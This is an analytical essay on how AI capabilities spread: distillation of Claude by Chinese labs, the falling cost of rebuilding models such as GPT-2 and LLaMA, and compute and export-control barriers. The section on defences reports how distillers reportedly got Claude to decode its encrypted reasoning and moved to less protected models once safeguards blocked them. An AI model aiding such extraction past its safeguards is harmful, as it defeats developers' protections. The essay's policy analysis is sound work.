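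The newsletter AI Under Heaven reported that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a meeting of the company's AI division to stop distilling any model that ByteDance had not made. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid provoking the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave a different reason. It paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation "essentially merely replicates Claude's existing capabilities" and could keep closing the gap with rivals but would hardly let ByteDance surpass them. ByteDance had already banned distilling closed models in 2023, so the reported ban mainly widened an existing rule.

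The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reached the same conclusion, saying that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". The mathematics partly supports them both, because each distillation objective is at its minimum when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Imitation alone therefore gives no reason to expect the student to surpass the teacher. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, below the 79.8% of its teacher, R1.

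A distilled model can surpass its teacher, though. A developer can sample many answers and keep only the best, combine several teachers, or use distillation as a starting point for reinforcement learning. The last approach could save a follower months of early work and free it to look for its own improvements. AI Under Heaven itself credits Chinese laboratories with original advances, especially in making models more efficient.

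A good estimate of distillation's benefit would require training the same base model twice with the same computing budget, once with the teacher's outputs and once with the best data the developer could otherwise get. DeepSeek's comparison of 72.6% with 47% comes close to this for one student size and one kind of problem. Nobody has published anything similar for a leading Chinese model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to the February accusations, treated the size of the benefit as the core question, which remains open. If Anthropic's new defences hold, followers that depend heavily on Claude should progress more slowly, which may provide a rough test.

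### Defences and their effects

Developers mainly try to protect the model's reasoning, because it is the most valuable output for training a student model. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning and keeps the full text encrypted. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to make Claude convert the encrypted reasoning back into text. The company then tightened limits on how new accounts could alter earlier parts of a conversation.

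A second group of defences targets suspicious accounts. Anthropic looks for accounts that behave alike, tries to attribute them to one organisation, and can demand proof of identity. The joint advisory recommends watching for subscriptions with implausibly heavy use. It also suggests subtly altering replies to suspected distillers to make the replies less useful as training data, though this could harm honest customers whom the developer wrongly suspects. Both Anthropic and the agencies want model developers and cloud companies to share what they find, because a distiller blocked by one company can move to another.

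The first results of these defences were discouraging. Anthropic announced them in February but counted far more exchanges over the following months. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but Alibaba also seems to have adapted quickly. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic soon moved to a second pool.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three parts of the defence: control over how reasoning data moves between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and penalties for repeat offenders, including usage caps and charges for blocked requests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards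 sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, the classifier would wrongly block fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests.

A reduction of this size would be a real obstacle, but the figure comes from Anthropic alone and can cover only extraction that the company can detect or estimate. The remaining extraction could also be enough to train on. If the same percentages applied to the 190 million exchanges in the September report, between 1.9 million and 19 million would be left. That is more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its student models, although the reasoning in those exchanges might be much poorer.

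Purchased transcripts are harder to control. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells Claude to students, professors, programmers and companies in China at 70 to 90% below the official price. The resellers, known as transfer stations, can charge so little partly because they exploit free sign-up credits and sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. Ordinary users of Claude therefore help to pay for distillation. Uren expects this market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban. He wrote before the October measures, which could make the resellers' records less valuable by keeping the full reasoning out of them, but the records would still contain the finished answers and code.

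Zhipu's attempt to copy cyber skills from American models shows that safeguards can protect one model without stopping the copying. Anthropic says Zhipu first targeted its Fable model, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which it judged less well protected. The other company's model supplied the answers, and the older Claude mostly graded them. Zhipu then released GLM-5.3, which the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence judged better at cyber tasks than any earlier open-weight model, according to The Tribune. It is not known how much of that ability came from the American models. But a distiller blocked by one model's safeguards can look for the least protected model that is good enough.

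### What a copier still needs

Keeping a model's weights private therefore does not keep its capabilities private if anyone can buy access to it. Withholding access as well is more effective, but it also shuts out ordinary customers. Anthropic says it saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Uren similarly argues that the export controls the US government briefly placed on Mythos and Fable probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, because they stopped nearly everyone from using the models.

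If a developer does sell access to a model, filtering out dangerous subjects may not be enough. Anthropic says its research found that distilled reasoning can help a student model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the transcripts contain little about either subject, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the student. Anthropic gives no figures, but the finding is plausible because s1's habits of reasoning transferred well to new problems.

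Still, stealing a model's weights gives a thief the whole model at once, while distillation transfers only the skills that the examples cover and the student model can absorb. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, acknowledged in an April memorandum that distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models.

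The student also has to be a strong model already. Fine-tuning s1 took about seven chip-hours, or at most 2.5 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. But s1 was built on a Qwen model with about 32 billion parameters, from a generation that Alibaba trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that original training took around 3.5 × 10^24 operations, more than 100,000 times as many as the fine-tuning. As with the chatbots built on LLaMA, another company had paid for the original training, but this time that company had published the weights itself.

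A company trying to match the newest closed models may not find a good enough base model to download, and fine-tuning is only part of the work. It also needs computing power to train large students, run reinforcement learning and test the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips. Matching frontier models through distillation is therefore more feasible for well-funded developers than for small criminal groups. Those groups benefit when such a developer publishes the student's weights, as several of the accused companies do.

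## How the cost of rebuilding an existing model falls

A rival can also match a closed model by training a comparable one from scratch, without stealing its weights or copying its answers. This usually costs less than training the original did, and the cost falls the longer the rival waits. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training a model to label the photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

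Some of the saving comes from knowing that the result is possible. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examines how models like OpenAI's GPT-3 spread between 2020 and 2022. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build such a model, but had not realised how useful it would be. The study roughly estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, nobody else would have made the same discovery for another six months, with a plausible range of one to 18 months.

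A later developer can also reuse published methods and code, though frontier developers now publish less. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. The other two savings are easier to quantify. Chips do more work for the same money, and better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer calculations.

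### The price of a training run

The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model, its training compute, is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 arises because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The cost then depends on how fast the chips work and what they cost to rent:

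cost ≈ *C* ÷ (useful operations per chip-hour) × (price of a chip-hour)

Meta trained LLaMA-65B, the largest version of the model that leaked in 2023, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.5 × 10^23, operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, around 40% of the theoretical speed of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes about 380,000 chip-hours and costs about $760,000. Meta used older chips, so this is an estimate of what a later builder would pay.

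If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, a developer could reach the same ability three years later with 1/27 of the computing, for about $28,000. That assumes the price of computing doesn't change. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years. If that trend continued, the cost after three years would be closer to $10,000.

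These figures cover one successful run and leave out salaries, data and failed attempts. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and all the project's computing, including experiments, cost $49 million. The same ratio would raise the first LLaMA figure from $760,000 to about $3 million.

### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold yearly gain is the least certain assumption in the example. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates a factor of about six. After three years, matching LLaMA's ability would cost around $3,500 at Epoch AI's rate and less than $4 at the highest rate.

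The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models by their estimated capability and looks for those that reach a given level with less compute than any earlier model. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute, and came out a month later. Some developers are more efficient than others at any given time, so comparing two models can reveal a large saving without showing how long it took to achieve.

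*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that any single rate applies to everyone. In tiny training runs of about 10^15 operations, all the improvements it tested together gave only about an eightfold gain over LSTMs, an older design for language models. The gains were far larger at the scale of 2023's leading models. There, 72% of the gain (measured on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing LSTMs with the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from better balancing a model's size against the amount of training text.

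LLaMA already had both improvements. It was a Transformer, and Meta trained it on more than 20 tokens per parameter, close to the balance researchers then recommended. Any further threefold gains in the LLaMA example therefore have to come from newer ideas. Small developers may also gain less than the headline rates imply, since those rates mostly describe large models.

### GPT-2, from 2019 to 2026

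OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. It initially published only a version 8% of that size, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Larger versions followed in May and August. The full model came out on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). OpenAI called this a staged release. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the intervals gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits of each version before publishing a larger one.

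Other people had rebuilt the model by then. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, described his attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, published in June under the name ConnorJL. He had never worked with this kind of model. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and Google lent him the chips for the training, which took around a week. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

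In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face, which hosts and develops AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI had chosen staged releases of their own. So the full-size weights were still unavailable partly because some people who could rebuild the model chose not to publish it.

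Later the same month, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of a full-size replica of GPT-2, which they and their colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2*. The students had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted code that the Allen Institute and the University of Washington had written for a similar model, Grover, and assembled their own training text from web pages linked on Reddit. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. They estimated that the cloud computing was worth about $50,000.

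The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that OpenAI's own run cost about $43,000 at the cloud prices of the time (reproduced in Willison, 2026), so the students' computing was no cheaper. They saved on research because they knew what to build and had most of the code, and Google donated computing to them, as it had to Leahy. A withheld model can be easy to rebuild after a few months, even with little improvement in chips and algorithms, if the methods are public and the original was cheap.

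Cheaper computing helped lower the cost over the following years. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that slightly beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests in about three hours on eight H100 chips, for $73. By 5 February the record on the leaderboard for his nanochat project had fallen to 2.76 hours, or about $66 at the same hourly price. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy calculates that the cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which he credits to better chips, software, algorithms and data together. He thinks further savings are likely. Still, that rate is below even the lowest estimate for algorithms alone, which fits the finding that small models benefit less. The result also casts doubt on the highest estimate, which implies that a developer could match LLaMA-65B, a far stronger model, for $4, when matching GPT-2 still costs about $70.

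### What people concluded from the staged release

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it had found "no strong evidence of misuse" of the earlier versions. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so OpenAI expected little additional harm. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for use on its own. OpenAI also conceded that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release". Other developers had by then published larger models, but OpenAI finished the staged release as planned because it wanted to provide a test case for more powerful models in future.

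MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports the criticism. Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting the text they generate. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute, praised the intention but questioned the fanfare. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to start creating them. Clark later became more cautious about regulation and, in a post quoted by Willison (2024), warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

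Cohen's point about countermeasures has some support. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes* (2023) reports that the students' collection of text helped Facebook develop RoBERTa, the model on which OpenAI built its GPT-2 detector. The collection was still the most downloaded dataset on Hugging Face in early 2023. Gokaslan attributed its popularity to OpenAI's refusal to release the original dataset.

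The GPT-2 episode is mainly evidence about whether withholding is feasible. OpenAI held back the full-size weights for about six months, when students needed only tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to rebuild the model. The episode is weak evidence about whether the delay prevented harm. OpenAI found no misuse of the smaller models but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and GPT-2 was not especially dangerous by later standards.

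### GPT-3 and its replicas

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020 and offered only through its own service, took longer to match. It had 175 billion parameters, and training it took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, more compute than most people who wanted a copy could get.

| Model | Date | Developer | Parameters | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | None |
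| GPT-J | June 2021 | EleutherAI | 6 billion | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Meta | 175 billion | Researchers whom Meta approved |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | BigScience | 176 billion | Anyone |

EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that Leahy had helped to found, trained GPT-J on chips that Google again donated. GPT-J was roughly as good as a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, but much weaker than the full model. By the formula above, training it on about 400 billion tokens took less than 5% of GPT-3's compute. EleutherAI then tried to replicate the full GPT-3 but, according to Rethink Priorities, did not succeed.

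Meta's OPT-175B, released 23 months after GPT-3, was the first explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 that succeeded. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost $1.7 million, about a seventh of GPT-3's $12 million, and that computing for the whole project cost $6 million. Much of the saving came from using chips that could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. BLOOM, one of the first models of this size that anyone could download, came from BigScience, a research collaboration organised by Hugging Face. French research agencies contributed more than $3 million for the computing.

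Better algorithms could have reduced the cost further. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that models like GPT-3 were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. By their formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens should perform as well as GPT-3. Training it would take 6 × 15 billion × 1.2 trillion, or roughly 1.1 × 10^23 operations, a third of what OpenAI used. The finding came too late for Meta to use when it trained OPT.

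Within seven months of GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, but it didn't publish the weights. A public equivalent took longer because few organisations could afford to build one, and most of those that could kept theirs private. Rethink Priorities found that every publicly known model of this class in the two years after GPT-3 probably came from a company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. It considered access to computing power the main obstacle, followed by expertise.

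### Wider access and a moving frontier

Falling costs help followers, but they help leaders as well. Pilz and colleagues express this with two functions. One converts the money a developer invests, *i*, into computing, and the other converts computing into a model's performance, *p*:

*p* = *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*))

Better chips raise *f*_h and better algorithms raise *f*_a. Either improvement shifts the whole curve of performance against spending. Developers can then reach a given level of performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, or get a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Because both effects come from the same shift, cheaper training cannot spread old capabilities without also helping the biggest spenders reach new ones.

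A simplified calculation shows how the two fit together. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, everyone shares the improvement, and a leader always spends *k* times as much as a follower. The follower then reaches each capability

ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

years after the leader. If the leader spends 100 times as much, the wait is 4.2 years when *g* is 3, 2.6 years when it is 6, and 1.1 years when it is 60. The follower eventually reaches everything the leader has today and never catches up.

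Real developers depart from these assumptions in ways that both hinder and help followers. Leaders have increased their spending much faster than other developers have. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that training cost about $4.6 million for GPT-3, which is lower than Rethink Priorities' estimate, and up to $100 million for GPT-4. Leaders also keep many of their algorithmic advances secret, which lengthens the wait. But a follower can catch up completely on tasks that have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra computing power adds almost nothing.

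People who call the spread of a capability "inevitable" may be right about a fixed capability and wrong about the frontier. Ability equal to LLaMA's would very likely have become cheap by now even if no one had leaked the weights. But the argument that withholding weights is futile depends on small groups soon being able to match the most capable models of 2026, and LLaMA's case doesn't establish that. How soon a follower can match a model depends on its budget, and the best-funded rival could do it years before a lone individual. Publishing the weights removes that gap, because anyone who downloads them avoids the cost of training.

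Inevitability also depends on continued progress. *The Closing Window* warns that if algorithms keep improving without slowing, rules based on the size of a training run will eventually fail, for instance once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. A government that expected this could treat restriction as a way to gain time, or try to slow the spread of the algorithms themselves.

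Some dangerous capabilities may never have been expensive. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, took only about 10^20 operations to train, and that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon. At the chip prices assumed for LLaMA, 10^20 operations would cost about $140. Computing cost is no barrier to rebuilding such a model, so any protection would have to come from scarce data or expertise, or from controls on laboratory materials.

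### When frontier ability fits on a home computer

Many people who will never train a large model could still run one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running models at a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year. The causes include competition and better hardware as well as better algorithms. This is the price of using a trained model, and it doesn't directly measure the cost of training one.

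In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, match frontier performance after 6 to 12 months. The card then cost under $2,500. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG published in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier. Epoch cautioned that the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

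More than a year later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, includes no newer estimate for consumer hardware. The best open-weight models have meanwhile become far too large for such hardware. Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 GB, which would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090 cards at 32 GB each. In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), a developer who works on local AI, predicted that a model running on one such card would match the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. This is one developer's forecast, but the lag is longer than the one Epoch measured in 2025, and it is counted from an open model instead of the best closed models.

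Owners of gaming cards also depend on someone else to train the models they run. A compressed copy of the Qwen model behind s1 would fit on an RTX 5090, but the model's original training would cost nearly $5 million at the prices used for LLaMA.

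## Compute, data and talent as barriers at the frontier

A developer that wants to match a model from a few years ago can wait until better chips and algorithms make the job cheap. To match the newest models, it needs nearly the same resources as the leaders at nearly the same time. Those resources are computing power, training data that nobody can just download, and people who know how to train a model of that size. Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, and in 2026 their most serious shortage was computing power.

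### The computing for a frontier run

Leading developers rarely disclose how much computing they use, so take a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations as an illustration. That is about 900 times as much as Meta used for LLaMA-65B. If each chip again performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes

5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 350 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour per chip, the training run costs about $700 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for developing a leading model. If experiments and failed attempts multiplied the cost by four, as they did for GPT-3, computing for the whole project would cost nearly $3 billion.

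A developer with 100,000 chips could finish the run in about 145 days, while one with 16,000 would need about two and a half years. The leaders would have moved on to newer models long before then.

A developer short of chips does not have to start at once, because better algorithms will shorten the run. If the run would take *T* years today and algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, a developer that waits *t* years before starting will finish after

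*t* + *T* ÷ *g*^*t*

years. When *T* is 2.5 and *g* is 3, the best plan is to wait 11 months and then train for another 11. The developer finishes after 22 months instead of 30, but a rival with 100,000 chips would have had the same model in under five.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

People who doubt that compute is much of a barrier often cite DeepSeek. In January 2025 the company released R1, which rivalled the best American models, and the public learned that DeepSeek had spent only about $6 million on training. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as 80,000 Hours, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, recalled in November 2026.

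The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. According to OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* (2026), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for almost 2.8 million chip-hours. That would have taken the cluster about 57 days. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 2.788 million chip-hours come to about $5.6 million.

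That amount covers only the final training of V3. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledged in its report, as well as salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had been paying for computing for years. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) reported that the fund invested 1 billion yuan, then roughly $150 million, in a cluster of about 10,000 older Nvidia chips. That cluster, which the V3 figure also excludes, let High-Flyer's researchers experiment long before V3.

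The $5.6 million is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of training such a model for a team that already has the methods, staff and chips, but a newcomer would have to spend much more. The figure is also for a model from December 2024. The illustrative run of 5 × 10^26 operations needs about 125 times as many chip-hours as V3 did, and would take 19 years on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips.

### Liang Wenfeng on the shortage of chips

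DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described computing as the company's main constraint. He spoke to investors on 20 May 2026, and a transcript began to circulate in July. Spider's Web's *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the full transcript and that DeepSeek has not vouched for the quotations. The general message has better support, because the state-owned outlet Yicai reported it from minutes it had seen. Yicai's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, by Zhang, quotes Liang as saying that the biggest gap with the United States "lies in resources".

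Liang told the investors that DeepSeek would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a model that uses 800 billion parameters for each token. Huawei had offered DeepSeek 16,000. If a run took 100 days on 200,000 chips, it would take nearly three and a half years on 16,000. Liang also said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips from Nvidia's older H series. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would occupy all of them for about two years. OKdiario cautions that Liang did not explain how he had compared the two companies' chips, so his ratio of four to one is only a rough guide.

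DeepSeek had enough money for such a run. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026) reports that the company raised 50 billion yuan that May, which is about $7.5 billion, or ten times the illustrative $700 million. But it could not buy enough of the chips it wanted. Liang was speaking to investors, so he had a reason to emphasize a shortage of chips rather than a shortage of ideas. Still, his figures were not reassuring, and he told them that Huawei's capacity shortage was "currently basically unsolvable" and would last at least three years.

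According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, Huawei expected to make 750,000 of these chips in 2026 for the whole Chinese industry. That would be enough for nearly four clusters of the size Liang wanted, so China could perhaps equip one developer by neglecting the others. Liang complained that too many Chinese companies were building the same kind of model and spreading resources thinly. But those companies also need chips to serve their customers, and on Huawei's roadmap the version designed for training was not due until the last quarter of the year.

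### How much computing China has

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much new computing power. It expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's total by the end of 2027. China would be much further behind if its companies could use only Chinese chips.

A follower's delay in years is ln *k* ÷ ln *g*, where *k* is its disadvantage in computing power and *g* is the yearly improvement in efficiency. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a sixteenfold disadvantage puts the follower about two and a half years behind. At a sixfold rate, the delay is about 19 months. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours calculate a 13-month gap from computing alone, but the gap they observe is about half that. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says distillation closes roughly half the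 gap, which it equates to having four times as many chips. These figures are consistent, because four times as many chips would reduce a sixteenfold disadvantage to fourfold, which halves the delay under the formula.

National compute totals can also overstate what developers can use. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many of China's new government-backed data centres were running at only around 20 to 30% of capacity (*China’s data centre boom turns risky bet as returns falter*, Malay Mail, 2025). Local governments had built many of them in remote western regions without considering what customers needed. A developer cannot train a large model on chips scattered among unconnected sites, however many there are in total.

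Chinese companies obtain American chips in several ways. The US government allows some sales. In January 2026 it agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Beijing, however, told its companies to hold off buying them in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. 80,000 Hours says Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, mostly made for games and design, and used them for AI. Others buy smuggled chips. One smuggling network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips.

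Renting abroad has been Chinese developers' largest source of restricted chips. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases holding 15 hard drives each, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, and planned to train a model and fly home with it. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, believes Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on recent Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. If he is right, one of the strongest open-weight models was trained on chips that American policy was supposed to keep from its developer.

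### Data that somebody has to make

A developer can collect much of the public web by itself, but frontier models also learn from material that people create specifically for training. A lawyer might write a difficult contract question and a guide to marking the answers. An engineer might build an environment for reinforcement learning, such as a broken program that the model must fix so that it passes hidden tests. Developers also study usage logs, which record what customers ask for and where the model fails.

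In the transcript published by Momentum Works, Liang says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. He says expert labelling costs as much in China as in the United States, and DeepSeek can't afford to match American spending. But when an investor asks whether the new funding will help, he answers that the real limit is time. Chinese companies had been working seriously on the problem for only about half a year, and he expected them to have it fairly well under control within a year. These answers are hard to reconcile, and the second is more convenient for someone who has just raised money.

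Slow data labelling contributed to the delay of DeepSeek's R2 model in 2025, according to Finansavisen's *Financial Times* (2025), a Norwegian summary of the British newspaper's reporting.

American developers have more customers to learn from and more revenue to spend on experts than Chinese developers do. 80,000 Hours says ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishing weights adds to the Chinese companies' disadvantage. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that DeepSeek earns nothing when businesses run its models on their own machines. DeepSeek also doesn't see how people use those copies.

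Distillation can replace some of this work, so the data barrier depends partly on how well American developers protect their models. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had turned to Google's and Meta's models because collecting data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become so difficult, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has said Kimi K3's performance came from original changes to its design.

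### Talent and unpublished know-how

Talent appears to be the weakest of the three barriers for China. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, and that a growing number stay to work. Liang told investors that shortages of trained people disappear within two or three years in any new industry. According to the introduction to an earlier interview with him by the journalist Lily Yu, DeepSeek got more out of young, locally trained researchers than competitors got from expensive recruits who had returned from abroad.

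Researchers need chips to test their ideas. According to Spider's Web, Liang said the chip shortage made it harder to keep the best specialists. A country can therefore train plenty of researchers and still lose some to laboratories with more computing power.

Published ideas spread more easily than practical skill with a particular system. Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that Alibaba's Qwen3 had adopted DeepSeek's published ideas, including its method for teaching a model to reason, and made them more efficient. After R1's success, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It returned to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the finished model. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei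 chip failure* (2025) took the episode as a sign of the limits of Chinese processors. The attempt also failed even though both companies wanted to share what they knew, so reading a competitor's paper is unlikely to be enough for a team attempting something equally unfamiliar.

Computing power may replace some of this human skill. Liang said DeepSeek wanted each new model to help its researchers build the next. Transformer reported in July that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total. If AI systems take over more of the research, a shortage of chips will slow the discovery of new methods as well as the training of new models.

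### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2024 it extended the controls on the high-speed memory that AI chips need and on chipmaking machines, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Chinese companies could still rent chips, a gap that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces to an October 2023 rule. In that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which oversees export controls, barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that rented out its chips to a Chinese company. BIS guidance in mid-2026 confirmed that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere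 in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others.

BIS closed most of that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives more than 12 million units of total processing performance to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This measure multiplies a chip's top speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a conversion of the limit to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

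A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take 750 such chips about 53 years. The same chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in roughly five months. The limit therefore allows experiments, fine-tuning and the training of models like those of 2024, but not training at the frontier.

BIS anticipated several ways of avoiding the rule. Linked data centres are treated as a single data centre, and the rule still applies when a customer rents through an intermediary. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it also covers a customer that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that reports monthly. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos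 on social media. That exemption may be hard to police, because the same chips can train a language model.

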